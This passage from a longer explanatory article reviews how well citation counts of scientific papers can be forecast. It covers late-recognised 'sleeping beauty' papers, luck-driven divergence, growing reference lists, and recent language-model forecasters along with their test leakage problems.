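In real data, some papers and researchers attract citations faster than others year after year, so the artificial careers do not show that future citations are unpredictable. *Citation models and research evaluation* (Traag, 2022) shows that if each paper has its own constant citation rate, papers with more past citations will also gain more new ones, even without preferential attachment. A forecast based on past citations would then correctly predict which papers gain more. Scoring only the new citations still gives the forecast credit for this, but removes the credit for citations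 already counted.

*Non-cumulative measures of researcher citation impact* (2021) obtained a much higher score with a measure that can fall as well as rise. The measure's average over years three to five of a researcher's career accounted for 74% of the variation in its average over years six to eight. But the analysis pooled groups of researchers that were expected to differ greatly, including two named after mathematics prizes, the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize. Differences between the groups would raise the score even if the measure could not distinguish researchers within a group.

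### Other naive forecasts

A "no change" forecast assumes no further citations only when it is applied to a paper's cumulative count. If it is applied to yearly citations instead, the total keeps growing at a steady rate. *Predicting the Citation Count and CiteScore of Journals One Year in Advance* (2022) used the yearly version as a baseline for journals, assuming that a journal receives as many citations next year as it did last year.

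For short forecasts, assuming a steady citation rate can be more accurate than assuming no further citations. The 2002 paper from the first section had 20 citations by 2006, four of them received that year. At four a year, it would have 28 by 2008. It actually had 25, so the steady-rate forecast was three too high and the no-change forecast was five too low.

Over decades, a forecast that assumes a steady citation rate is usually too high, because papers tend to be cited less as they age. The paper with 52 citations at age five had received about 13 of them in its fifth year. At that rate it would have 377 by age thirty, 201 more than the 176 on its curve, while the no-change forecast is 124 too low. The steady rate would do better for papers that continue to be cited at the same rate or are cited more with age, for which the no-change forecast has its largest errors.

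## Papers that leave the predicted path

Some papers' citation counts end up far from any forecast. The main causes are outside events or late recognition, chance citations that lead to more citations, and changes in how researchers cite. A longer training period, a wider envelope or a different model may help, depending on the cause.

### Outside events and late recognition

John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published their theory of superconductivity in *Physical Review* in 1957. According to Redner, citations to the paper peaked in the 1960s, then declined to a low in 1985. High-temperature superconductivity was discovered a year later, and citations to the paper rose again in what Wang and Barabási call a "second act". Nothing in the paper's first 28 years of citations could have predicted the discovery. Fitting a model to more years of the decline would probably have made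 its forecast worse, because it would have predicted few further citations and put a narrower envelope around them.

Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks, from around 1960, was well regarded in mathematics but had little impact elsewhere. Its citations rose sharply after network science emerged in 1999. Researchers use the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that goes largely unnoticed for years before a burst of citations. Wang et al. acknowledge that their model can't account for this kind of delayed impact or for a second rise in citations.

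#### How common late recognition is

Estimates of how many papers have delayed recognition depend almost entirely on the definition. *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets* reviews several definitions, including one by Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield that gave 1.3 papers per 10,000. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) ranked 22 million papers by a score instead of setting thresholds.

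| Source | Definition | Papers per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Redner | Published before 1961, over 250 citations, average citation age above 70% of the paper's age | 0.3 (12 of 353,268) |
| Glänzel and Garfield | Neglected at first, highly cited later | 1.3 |
| Ke and colleagues | Top 0.1% by score | 10, by construction |
| Reia and Fontanari | Slow-rising class of well-cited physics papers | 800 |
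| Costas and colleagues | Slow to reach half of their citations, compared with similar papers | 2,000 |

Redner's share is low partly because the total includes papers published after 1960, which could not qualify. Thresholds can also classify the same paper differently in different datasets. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* applied the criteria of Anthony van Raan, who coined the term "sleeping beauty", to a newer dataset, and some of van Raan's own examples no longer qualified.

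To calculate their score, the beauty coefficient, Ke and colleagues draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to those in its peak year. They then add up how far the actual yearly counts fall below the line:

B = sum from t = 0 to the peak year of (ℓₜ − yₜ) / max(1, yₜ)

Here yₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper scores zero if its yearly citations rise by the same amount each year until they peak. A paper with no citations until a peak of 20 scores 30 if the peak comes in year four and 190 if it comes in year twenty. The 1935 paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete scores 2,258. Ke and colleagues found no natural gap in scores between sleeping beauties and other papers.

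Wang and Barabási write that more than 7% of papers in multidisciplinary journals are sleeping beauties, compared with 2–3% in specialised fields. They appear to have misread Ke and colleagues, who report that 7.4% of the top-scoring 0.1% of papers came from multidisciplinary journals. That figure is these journals' share of the sleeping beauties, so it doesn't show what proportion of their papers are sleeping beauties.

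The score can't be used for forecasting because calculating it requires knowing the year in which a paper's citations peaked. It also excludes everything after the peak, so it doesn't capture a second rise in citations that is smaller than the first.

Many revivals come from citations outside a paper's own field. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Three of the top fifteen appeared in *Physical Review* journals but did not rank near the top when Ke and colleagues counted only citations from those journals. Wang et al. also counted only those citations in their coverage test, so revivals of this kind would barely show up in it.

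#### Adding a second peak

He, Lei and Wang (2018), in *Modeling citation dynamics of "atypical" articles*, sorted irregular histories into late awakenings, second acts and combinations of the two, then built a model for second acts. One simple way to write such a model is to add a second wave to the 2013 formula:

c(t) = m[exp(λ₁Φ₁ + λ₂Φ₂) − 1]

Φ₂ stays at zero until the outside event and then rises to 1, with its own immediacy and longevity. If m is 30 and both λ₁ and λ₂ are 1, the first wave brings 51.5 citations and the second brings another 140, because the paper is already well known when the second wave begins.

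This version has seven parameters, three for each of the two waves and one for the date of the event. A five-year history that ends before the event contains no information about the event's date or the three parameters of the second wave.

Wang and Barabási say that adding a second peak helps "to predict about 90% of the atypical cases", but they give no training period, horizon or error measure. The model's developers, He and colleagues, say it can accurately describe second acts and identify when the outside events happened. The 90% is therefore probably the share of irregular histories that the model can fit after the fact. It does not show that anyone in 1985 could have forecast the superconductivity paper's revival.

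#### What would help

A longer training period helps a little with papers in a "deep sleep", meaning they have hardly been cited. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that the chance of awakening from a deep sleep falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. Twenty years with hardly any citations are therefore stronger evidence than five that a paper will receive few in future, although they don't show which papers will be exceptions. The length of the sleep matters less for papers in a lighter sleep.

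Widening the prediction envelope is a poor way to handle rare events. If one paper in 10,000 revives, a 95% range can leave out every revival and still be calibrated, and widening every range to include them would make the forecasts useless for the other 9,999 papers. It would be better to give very high citation counts a small probability, as the Pareto tail found by Stegehuis and colleagues does.

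A model with a second peak becomes useful once a revival has begun. Data on related papers could also improve forecasts, because related papers sometimes revive together. Redner describes five papers on magnetic manganese compounds, published between 1951 and 1960, whose citations all surged more than forty years later when their subject came into fashion. A model that pooled papers by topic might have raised its forecasts for all five after the first few showed signs of revival, whereas a model fitted to each paper separately would have raised each forecast only after that paper's own citations began to rise.

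### Luck that builds on itself

Papers can also diverge without any outside event. In the model of Golosovsky (2019), in *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers*, early luck raises a paper's later citations. The model separates direct citations, from authors who find the paper on their own, from indirect ones, from authors whose papers also cite something that cites it. The expected number of citations per year at age t is

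ηR₀a(t) + sum over past citations of M(s)T(s)/R₀

The first term gives the direct citations as the product of the paper's fitness η, the average length of a reference list, R₀, and an ageing curve, a(t). The second term gives the indirect citations. A paper that cited the original s years ago now attracts an average of M(s) citations a year, and each of those new citing papers also cites the original with probability T(s)/R₀.

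In *Uncovering the dynamics of citations of scientific papers*, Golosovsky and Solomon (2014) estimated that the probability of an indirect citation for physics papers from 1984 started at about 31% and nearly halved each year. They attributed about 65% of references to indirect citation.

Each chance citation can therefore lead to others, so this is a self-exciting process like the one Bao and colleagues used for microblog posts. The feedback is stronger for well-known papers. Golosovsky and Solomon found that a new paper that cites two of the papers citing the original is about four times as likely to cite the original as a new paper that cites only one of them. A new paper that cites three is about nine times as likely to cite it.

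#### 4,000 papers of equal fitness

To measure the effect of luck, Golosovsky simulated 25 years of citations for 4,000 papers with the same fitness, then repeated this for other levels of fitness. The last column below gives the ranges that contained roughly the middle 80% of the simulated papers. The middle columns give the corresponding ranges for citations that arrive independently and for Shen and colleagues' reinforced Poisson process with known parameters.

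| Expected citations | Independent arrivals | Reinforced Poisson process (m = 30) | Golosovsky's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 to 14 | 6 to 15 | 3 to 18 |
| 100 | 87 to 113 | 74 to 127 | 54 to 135 |
| 1,000 | 960 to 1,040 | 770 to 1,245 | 680 to 1,150 |

The simulated range for a paper expected to get 100 citations is about three times as wide as it would be if citations arrived independently. Luck matters most, relative to the expected count, for papers with few citations.

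Wang et al. gave a prediction envelope for the Wang–Song–Barabási model, although Golosovsky says the model cannot provide margins of error for its forecasts. Shen and colleagues' version of the model includes chance gains in citations that lead to further gains. For a paper expected to get 1,000 citations, this version's predicted range is about as wide as Golosovsky's.

Golosovsky illustrates the role of chance with two papers that Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby published in 1966, with similar titles and the order of their names reversed. By 2018, the one with Lewontin's name first had around 900 citations and the other around 500. He puts the probability that two papers with such counts have the same fitness at about 10%, but his simulation shows how often papers of equal fitness end up that far apart, which is a different probability. He also thinks the paper that listed Lewontin first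 had a head start because Lewontin was better known, so the gap wasn't entirely luck.

#### The limit of two to three years

Golosovsky concludes that this feedback makes long-term prediction "almost futile" and limits forecasts to two or three years. The simulation only weakly supports so short a limit, because it measured the spread after 25 years without showing how the error grows from year to year. The spread was also moderate for well-cited papers, so a committee could easily tell a paper expected to get 1,000 citations from one expected to get 100.

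In *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, Golosovsky and Solomon (2012) followed 89 physics papers from 1984 that had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008, the papers' citation counts ranged from 40 to 2,254.

Citation counts in the group ranged from 40 to 2,254, a factor of 56. In the 2019 simulation, luck alone produces a range spanning a factor of 2.5 for a paper expected to get 100 citations. Even allowing for these counts being the extremes of the group, most of the difference needs an explanation other than luck.

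In 2012, Golosovsky and Solomon found that chance fluctuations were small and that a paper's citation rate in one year was correlated with its rate in the next. For papers with more than 1,000 citations, the correlation was above 0.9. This suggests that the 89 papers differed in lasting ways that weren't visible in their three-year totals. A few more years of data would have helped to distinguish them, contrary to what one would expect if luck were the main cause of their differences.

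The better argument for a short limit is that the simulation assumes the paper's fitness is known, while in practice Golosovsky estimates it from the first three years of citations. In his formulas, the long-run forecast for well-cited papers is roughly proportional to the three-year count. For a paper with 30 early citations, ordinary chance variation changes the forecast by about 17% in either direction. For a paper with three, the same kind of variation can cut the forecast to a third or nearly double it. The real errors will be larger, because early citations also lead to further citations.

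Golosovsky's pessimism about individual forecasts is compatible with the finding by Wang et al. that 93.5% of papers stayed inside their envelopes, because a range can be reliable even when the point forecast is usually far off. Suppose a forecaster expects each of 1,000 papers to get 100 citations and gives a range of 54 to 135. About 800 papers will end up inside the range, but if the counts roughly follow a bell curve, the forecast of 100 will be within 10% of the actual count for only about a quarter of the 1,000. Still, the high coverage at thirty years shows that some reliable forecasts about a paper are possible more than three years ahead.

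A longer training period improves the estimate of a paper's fitness and replaces some forecast citations with observed ones, but it cannot predict later chance variation. If the prediction envelope covers only uncertainty in the parameters, the right remedy is to widen it to include that variation. A self-exciting model helps to set the width but won't make the point forecast accurate. Golosovsky says his own model predicts highly cited papers poorly, and he considers it complementary to the Wang–Song–Barabási model, which he thinks works best for those papers.

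### Changes in citing habits

A forecast can fail even without outside events or bad luck if researchers start to cite differently. A forecast of a paper's citations at age thirty from the Wang–Song–Barabási model assumes that the model's constants for the whole literature, m, β and A, will stay the same for decades.

Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *The Memory of Science*, examined 837 million references in papers published between 1965 and 2012. The number of papers grew by about 4% a year and the number of references per paper by 1.8%, so the total number of references doubled roughly every twelve years. Five years after publication, the top 1% of papers from 1965 had at least 50 citations, while the top 1% from 2000 had at least 100. A prior on λ estimated from the older papers could therefore be too low for the newer ones.

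Growth in the number of papers cancels out in the model, but growth in the length of reference lists does not, because longer lists give every paper more chances to be cited. The paper in the earlier worked example had 113 citations at age five and a forecast of 422 at age thirty. If reference lists grow by 1.8% a year after the training period, it should gain about 50 more citations than the model predicts, which is about a sixth of the predicted new citations. This estimate excludes any further citations that the extra ones attract.

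#### Older references

It is less clear whether researchers have also begun to cite older work. Pan and colleagues found that the share of references to papers between about six and fifty years old rose by 25% on average, while the shares for newer and older papers fell. Wang and Barabási report that the average age of references stayed near 7.5 years from 1950 to 1970 and has risen since. By 2013, in four of nine broad research areas, at least 40% of citations went to papers ten or more years old.

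But Golosovsky and Solomon found almost the same mix of ages in reference lists from 1982 and 2010, although the average list grew from 21.5 references to 35. They compared papers from all the sciences in 1982 with papers from a single physics journal in 2010, so differences between fields could have hidden a change. Redner, who studied only *Physical Review* journals, also found no change over time. Physics may have changed less than other fields. If so, a model tested on physics papers could do worse elsewhere, because its ageing curve would assign too few citations to later decades.

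In *Loss of sustainability in scientific work*, Reisz, Servedio and colleagues (2022) tested whether they could forecast citations across the whole *Physical Review* network by assuming a fixed number of references per paper and steady exponential growth in publications. They predicted how strongly papers published in 2015 would favour work from each earlier year, compared with citing at random. For the most recent thirty years of cited work, the average error was about 17% when the forecast started in 2005 and 21% when it started in 1995.

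This is some evidence that preferences for newer work in physics are stable enough to forecast twenty years ahead. However, comparing citations with random citing removes the effect of any overall increase in the number of references, so the test could succeed even if reference lists grew much longer. The test also pools all the papers from a given year, so errors for individual papers can cancel out.

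#### Correcting for the changes

A longer training period helps only partly. Ten years of citations include some of the growth in reference lists, but a model with constant m wrongly attributes that growth to higher fitness or slower ageing. This may improve the forecast for a while, but if the growth later speeds up or stops, the forecast will not account for it.

Longer reference lists make nearly every forecast too low. A wider envelope would suit random scatter, but here, ranges wide enough to contain the higher counts would also extend further down, where fewer outcomes will fall. It would be better to raise the forecasts first and then widen the ranges to account for uncertainty about future growth.

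A different model helps most here. The corrections for longer reference lists by Yin and Wang and by Stegehuis and colleagues separate a paper's own appeal from changes that affect every paper. The forecaster still has to predict how reference lists will grow, but can use evidence from millions of papers to do so, whereas a single paper's fitness has to be estimated mostly from its own few citations.

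## Forecasts that add journals, authors and text

A growth-and-decay curve is fitted to a paper's early citations, and according to Golosovsky it takes two to three years of them to estimate the paper's fitness reliably. Forecasters who can't wait that long have to use other information, such as the journal, authors, references, text or number of people who have saved the paper to read.

### Readers, journals and authors in the first years

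In *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations*, Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025) tested many of these predictors on 293,538 papers from 2010–2012 with at least one author based in Italy. They predicted each paper's citations eleven years after publication, divided by the average for papers from the same field and year. They measured readership by the number of people who had saved the paper in Mendeley, a program for organising references.

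They fitted three regressions at each date from the year of publication (year 0) to year 6. The first uses only the paper's field and its citations so far. The second adds the journal's impact factor. The third also adds the paper's readership, type, length, funding, and numbers of authors and references, as well as whether it is free to read and whether its authors include a native English speaker or come from more than one country. The table gives the typical error on a logarithmic scale.

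| Citations counted up to | Citations and field | With impact factor | With all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0.427 | 0.396 | 0.363 |
| Year 1 | 0.312 | 0.305 | 0.289 |
| Year 2 | 0.242 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| Year 4 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.163 |
| Year 6 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.117 |

The extra predictors together cut the error by 15% in year 0, and the impact factor accounts for about half of that. The gain falls to 7% in year 1, 4% in year 2 and less than 2% in year 6. Waiting a year helps more than adding predictors. With citations and field alone, the error falls by 27% from year 0 to year 1, partly because the eleven-year total includes the citations already counted.

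Abramo and colleagues describe the scale as base-10, but errors this large are impossible on that scale, given the R² values and average impact they report. The numbers fit natural logarithms. If the scale is natural-log, a paper forecast to match its field's average typically ends up with 0.4 to 1.9 times that average when the forecast uses all the predictors in year 0, and 0.3 to 2.1 times when it uses only citations and field. By year six, the range is 0.8 to 1.2 times.

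The regressions also show how much each predictor matters when the others stay the same. The next table gives the change in predicted impact when a predictor doubles. (Strictly, both the predictor and the impact have one added to them, so that papers with zero citations or readers have a logarithm.)

| Predictor | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations so far | +18% | +64% | +97% |
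| Mendeley readers | +21% | +14% | +5% |
| Journal impact factor | +22% | +3% | −1% |
| Number of references | +7% | +1% | 0% |
| Number of pages | +4% | +3% | +1% |
| Number of authors | +3% | −1% | −1% |

The impact factor loses nearly all of its predictive value within two years, presumably because by then the paper's own citations reflect any advantage the journal gave it. Readership remains predictive for longer. In year 0, reviews had about 15% more predicted impact than conference papers. Free access and a native English-speaking author each added about 4%, authors in several countries 2% and funding 1%. By year 6, none of these changed predicted impact by more than about 1%.

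These results suggest that Stegehuis and colleagues lost little by leaving out page and reference counts, at least for papers with a year or two of citations.

The study's headline figures make the forecasts look better than they are. The full model has an R² of 0.76 in year 0, but the regressions have no constant term, so this R² measures the model against a forecast of zero for every paper. Forecasting the average impact for every paper would score well above zero on this measure. The simple correlation between impact in year 0 and in year 11 is only 0.39.

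Abramo and colleagues also fitted and scored the regressions on the same papers. Overfitting is not a concern, because they had more than a thousand papers for each parameter. But fitting the regression for 2012 papers requires citations up to 2023, so a forecaster can use it only on papers published at least eleven years later, when journals and Mendeley may predict citations differently.

They advise researchers to aim for prominent journals and international collaborations. The regressions can't support that advice, because they show which papers receive more citations but not what causes the difference.

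### The first twelve months

In *PRESCIENCE*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) predicted how many citations AI papers on arXiv would receive in their first twelve months. They trained their models on papers from October 2023 to September 2024 and tested them on papers from the following year.

The models combine many decision trees, which split papers by features such as the authors' past citations. A language model converts each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, so that the models can use the text. Rank correlation measures how well the predicted order of the papers matches the actual order, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

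| Information used | Average error, in citations | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Citation records of the authors and references | 4.79 | 0.37 |
| Title and abstract | 4.67 | 0.46 |
| Title and abstract, plus text of key references and the authors' earlier papers | 4.58 | 0.50 |
| All of the above | 4.52 | 0.51 |
| A model designed by an AI agent | 4.31 | 0.53 |

The agent spent twelve hours designing and testing models on 1,000 papers from the training period. Its best model uses much the same information as the others.

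Text ranked papers better than their authors' citation records did, but the records had the higher ordinary correlation with citation counts (0.36 against 0.29). That correlation depends heavily on a few highly cited papers, so authors' reputations may help most in identifying papers that become highly cited.

The best model's average error of 4.31 citations is large for these papers, which received an average of 5.77. At publication, the no-change forecast is zero for every paper, so its average error equals the average count, and the best model's error is about 25% lower. Forecasting the median count for every paper would also be more accurate than forecasting zero, perhaps by a lot, but it was not included in the comparison. The rank correlation is better evidence that the model works, because a forecast that is the same for every paper cannot rank them.

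The models predict the logarithm of the citation count plus one and then convert it back, which tends to give forecasts below the average count. Suppose a paper is equally likely to receive no citations or 15. The average count is 7.5, but the average of ln 1 and ln 16 is ln 4, which converts back to a forecast of 4 − 1 = 3 citations. Such forecasts can rank papers well, but their sum would underestimate a group's total citations.

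### One to five years ahead

Cao, Flicke and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Impact*, predicted a paper's citations in each of its first five years. They sampled two million papers from the Semantic Scholar database and trained their model on 800,000 of them, published between 2005 and 2017.

The model uses the paper's title, abstract, authors, institutions, venue (the journal or conference), field and publication date, along with its references and the works those references cite. Language models process the text, and a separate network processes the links between papers, people and venues. The model weights these sources differently for each paper and adjusts the result for the paper's field and date.

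The table gives the root mean square error in the logarithm of one plus the count. NAIP, an earlier method that also uses a language model, had the lowest average error of the competing methods.

| Papers and method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2017, new model | 0.577 | 0.670 | 0.725 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| 2018–2020, new model | 0.657 | 0.748 | 0.801 | 0.839 | 0.870 |
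| 2018–2020, NAIP | 0.698 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.904 | 0.935 |

The median paper from 2018–2020 had six citations after five years. If the model forecasts six citations, an error of 0.870 in either direction means the actual count was about two or 16. The improvement over NAIP is consistent but averages only about 7%.

Cao and colleagues retrained the model with one part removed at a time to see which parts mattered. On the 2018–2020 papers, the error rose by 12.9% without the large language model, 10.4% without the adjustment for field and date, and 4.2% without the network of links.

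#### Do the forecasts depend on author and venue?

Cao and colleagues also changed one piece of information at a time in 20 computer science papers. Changing the venue affected the forecast most, while changing the authors affected it much less. Authors may still matter, because the venue and references may already carry much of the same information.

They then altered the abstracts. Shuffling the sentences lowered the larger model's five-year forecast by 1.3 citations, while substituting another paper's abstract lowered it by 35 and substituting a generic text lowered it by 59. So the forecasts depend on what an abstract is about, but hardly at all on the order of its sentences.

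The sample of twenty papers is very small and was not typical. A fall of 59 citations is possible only if the original forecasts for these papers averaged at least 59, about ten times the median count. The database also lacks a venue for more than half of the two million papers, so the model must forecast their citations without its strongest predictor.

Including the journal in a forecast may well make it more accurate, as Larivière and Gingras's comparison of identical papers suggests. But a committee that uses such a forecast to avoid judging papers by their journals would still partly be doing so.

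#### Forecasts from text and date alone

Li and Jacobson (2026), in *MIRAI*, predict a paper's citations one to five years ahead from its title, abstract and publication date, without using its authors or venue. They count only citations from other arXiv papers, much as the tests on *Physical Review* counted only citations from within those journals. For papers from early 2021, the rank correlation between predicted and actual five-year counts was 0.62.

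This is higher than the 0.53 that Ajith and colleagues obtained at twelve months, but the two results are hard to compare. Ajith and colleagues ranked only AI papers, while Li and Jacobson ranked papers from every subject on arXiv together. A model can get part of that broader ranking right just by identifying fields whose papers receive more citations.

The choice of measure can determine whether forecasts appear to improve or worsen over a longer horizon. Li and Jacobson found that their forecasts improved from year one to year five, whereas the errors that Cao and colleagues report grew every year. The same forecasts can show both trends. Citation counts spread out as papers age, which raises the error measured in citations or their logarithms. The ranking of papers also comes to depend less on chance, since after one year a single citation can move a paper past thousands of others.

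These results can't be compared with a thirty-year test of the Wang–Song–Barabási model, because the forecasts used no early citations and looked at most five years ahead. None of these studies tested whether an abstract or an author's record still helps to predict a paper's citations thirty years after publication. The closest evidence comes from Stegehuis and colleagues, who used quantile regression to predict citations nearly thirty years ahead from a paper's journal and early citations.

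### Training on outcomes that were still in the future

To imitate a real forecast, a test must use newer papers than the model was trained on, and the outcomes used for training must have been available on the forecast date.

When the first test papers in PRESCIENCE appeared in October 2024, hardly any of the training papers were twelve months old. LLM4Impact has the same problem. Its later test papers start in 2018, but its training set includes five-year citation counts for papers from 2017, which were complete only in 2022. Someone forecasting in 2018 therefore could not have trained the same model.

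Li and Jacobson avoided this in their forecasts in 2021 by using five-year counts only for papers old enough to have them. For newer papers, they used shorter counts, down to one-year counts for papers published up to April 2020. This let the model learn from recent papers without using any citations from after the forecast date.

The difference matters because citation levels change. In Cao and colleagues' data, the median five-year citation count was five for papers from 2005–2017 and six for those from 2018–2020. A model trained on outcomes from 2022 already reflects part of that rise.

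Splitting papers at random makes a test even easier, because the model trains on papers from the same months as the test papers. In *ForeCite*, Hull and Bihlo (2025) trained language models on the full text of biomedical papers to predict their average monthly citations. Their best model reached a rank correlation of 0.83 on a random sample of papers published between 2000 and 2024.

They also trained a smaller model on papers from before 2023 and tested it on later ones. The ordinary correlation between its predictions and the actual rates was 0.72 on a random sample, but 0.51 on all papers from January 2023 to April 2025. Noise may explain some of the drop, since the newest papers had been out for only a few months. Even so, the lower figure is a better guide to how such a model would do in practice.

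### Later text in a language model's training data

Language models add another way for outcomes to leak into a forecast. Their training text may include papers, reviews and blog posts that discuss a test paper years after its publication. A model could then rate the paper highly because it became well known, even if nobody gave the model a citation count.

LLM4Impact could have seen the citation counts it forecasts during training. Its larger version uses Qwen2.5-7B, a language model released in 2024, to forecast citations for papers from 2005 to 2020, and most of those citations had already happened by 2024. Cao and colleagues argue that the model cannot have memorised the counts, because language models performed worst when simply asked for a forecast, with errors of 2.0 or more at year five, compared with 0.870 for the full model.

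That is good evidence that the models can't recite citation counts, but it doesn't rule out subtler leakage. Training on 800,000 known outcomes might teach the system to use signs of a paper's fame that the language model doesn't use when asked directly. The two test sets can't show whether this happens, because both contain only papers much older than the language model.

Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Metrics*, gave 17 language models multiple-choice questions about 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, such as who wrote a paper or where it appeared. The share of correct answers correlated only weakly with the papers' citations in May 2026, with a rank correlation of 0.15.

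The correlation was higher for the 2024 papers (0.19) than for the 2023 papers (0.06), although the 2024 papers had hardly any citations when developers trained the models. Shen, Zhao and Zhu conclude that the models had learned from early discussion of the papers, not from their citation counts. Training on that discussion would still be leakage in a forecast supposedly made on the day of publication. Some of the correlation may be harmless, because questions about authors gave the strongest signal and a model can recognise well-known authors from their earlier work.

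*BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research, cites evidence that language models told to ignore everything after a certain date still use later knowledge. It therefore includes only papers that first became public after the newest model's training cutoff. It dates each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which excluded 95 candidates with earlier preprints.

Ajith and colleagues come close to this standard. The language model that produced their embeddings came out in early 2024, before the first test papers. The AI agent that designed their best model was newer and may have had information about which AI topics had become popular, but it could affect the forecasts only through that model's design.

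Li and Jacobson were careful to compare their model, MIRAI, with language models whose training data ended before the test papers appeared. They used GPT-4o and Hermes 3, both trained on data up to 2023, to forecast two-year citations for 62,555 papers from early 2024. The rank correlation was 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.31 for Hermes 3, against 0.58 for MIRAI, which they had retrained with outcomes up to the end of 2023. But MIRAI's embeddings come from a more recent language model, whose training text may include later discussion of the test papers. The same concern applies to MIRAI's result for 2021.

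A proper test of five-year forecasts by a language model whose training data end in 2026 must use papers published after that date, and their citation counts over five years will not be complete until at least 2031. For now, twelve-month forecasts are much easier to test this way.

### Forecasts without ranges

Ajith and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Li and Jacobson all forecast a single number for each paper, with no range around it, so there is no coverage to test. A forecast of six citations could describe a paper that is sure to receive about six, or one that will probably receive none but could receive a hundred.

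The published errors allow only a rough estimate of the range. If the five-year errors in LLM4Impact followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale and were equally large for every paper, an 80% range around a forecast of six citations would run from about one to about 20. Both assumptions are doubtful. Cao and colleagues found larger errors in computer science than in any other field, so a range of the same width for every field would be too narrow there.

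Abramo and colleagues don't give ranges for individual papers either, though these would be easy to calculate from their regressions. They checked whether the errors followed a bell curve and found too many papers with far more citations than predicted for a bell curve to fit. Ranges based on a bell curve would therefore be too low for too many of these papers, which are the ones a committee most wants to find.

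Text and journals could also improve a citation model's prediction ranges. The reinforced Poisson process starts every paper with the same prior on relative fitness, but a forecast made at publication could give each paper its own prior. This prior would determine almost all of the model's forecast in the first months and matter less as citations arrived. In the earlier example of a paper with 52 citations after five years, it would have about a fifth of the weight.
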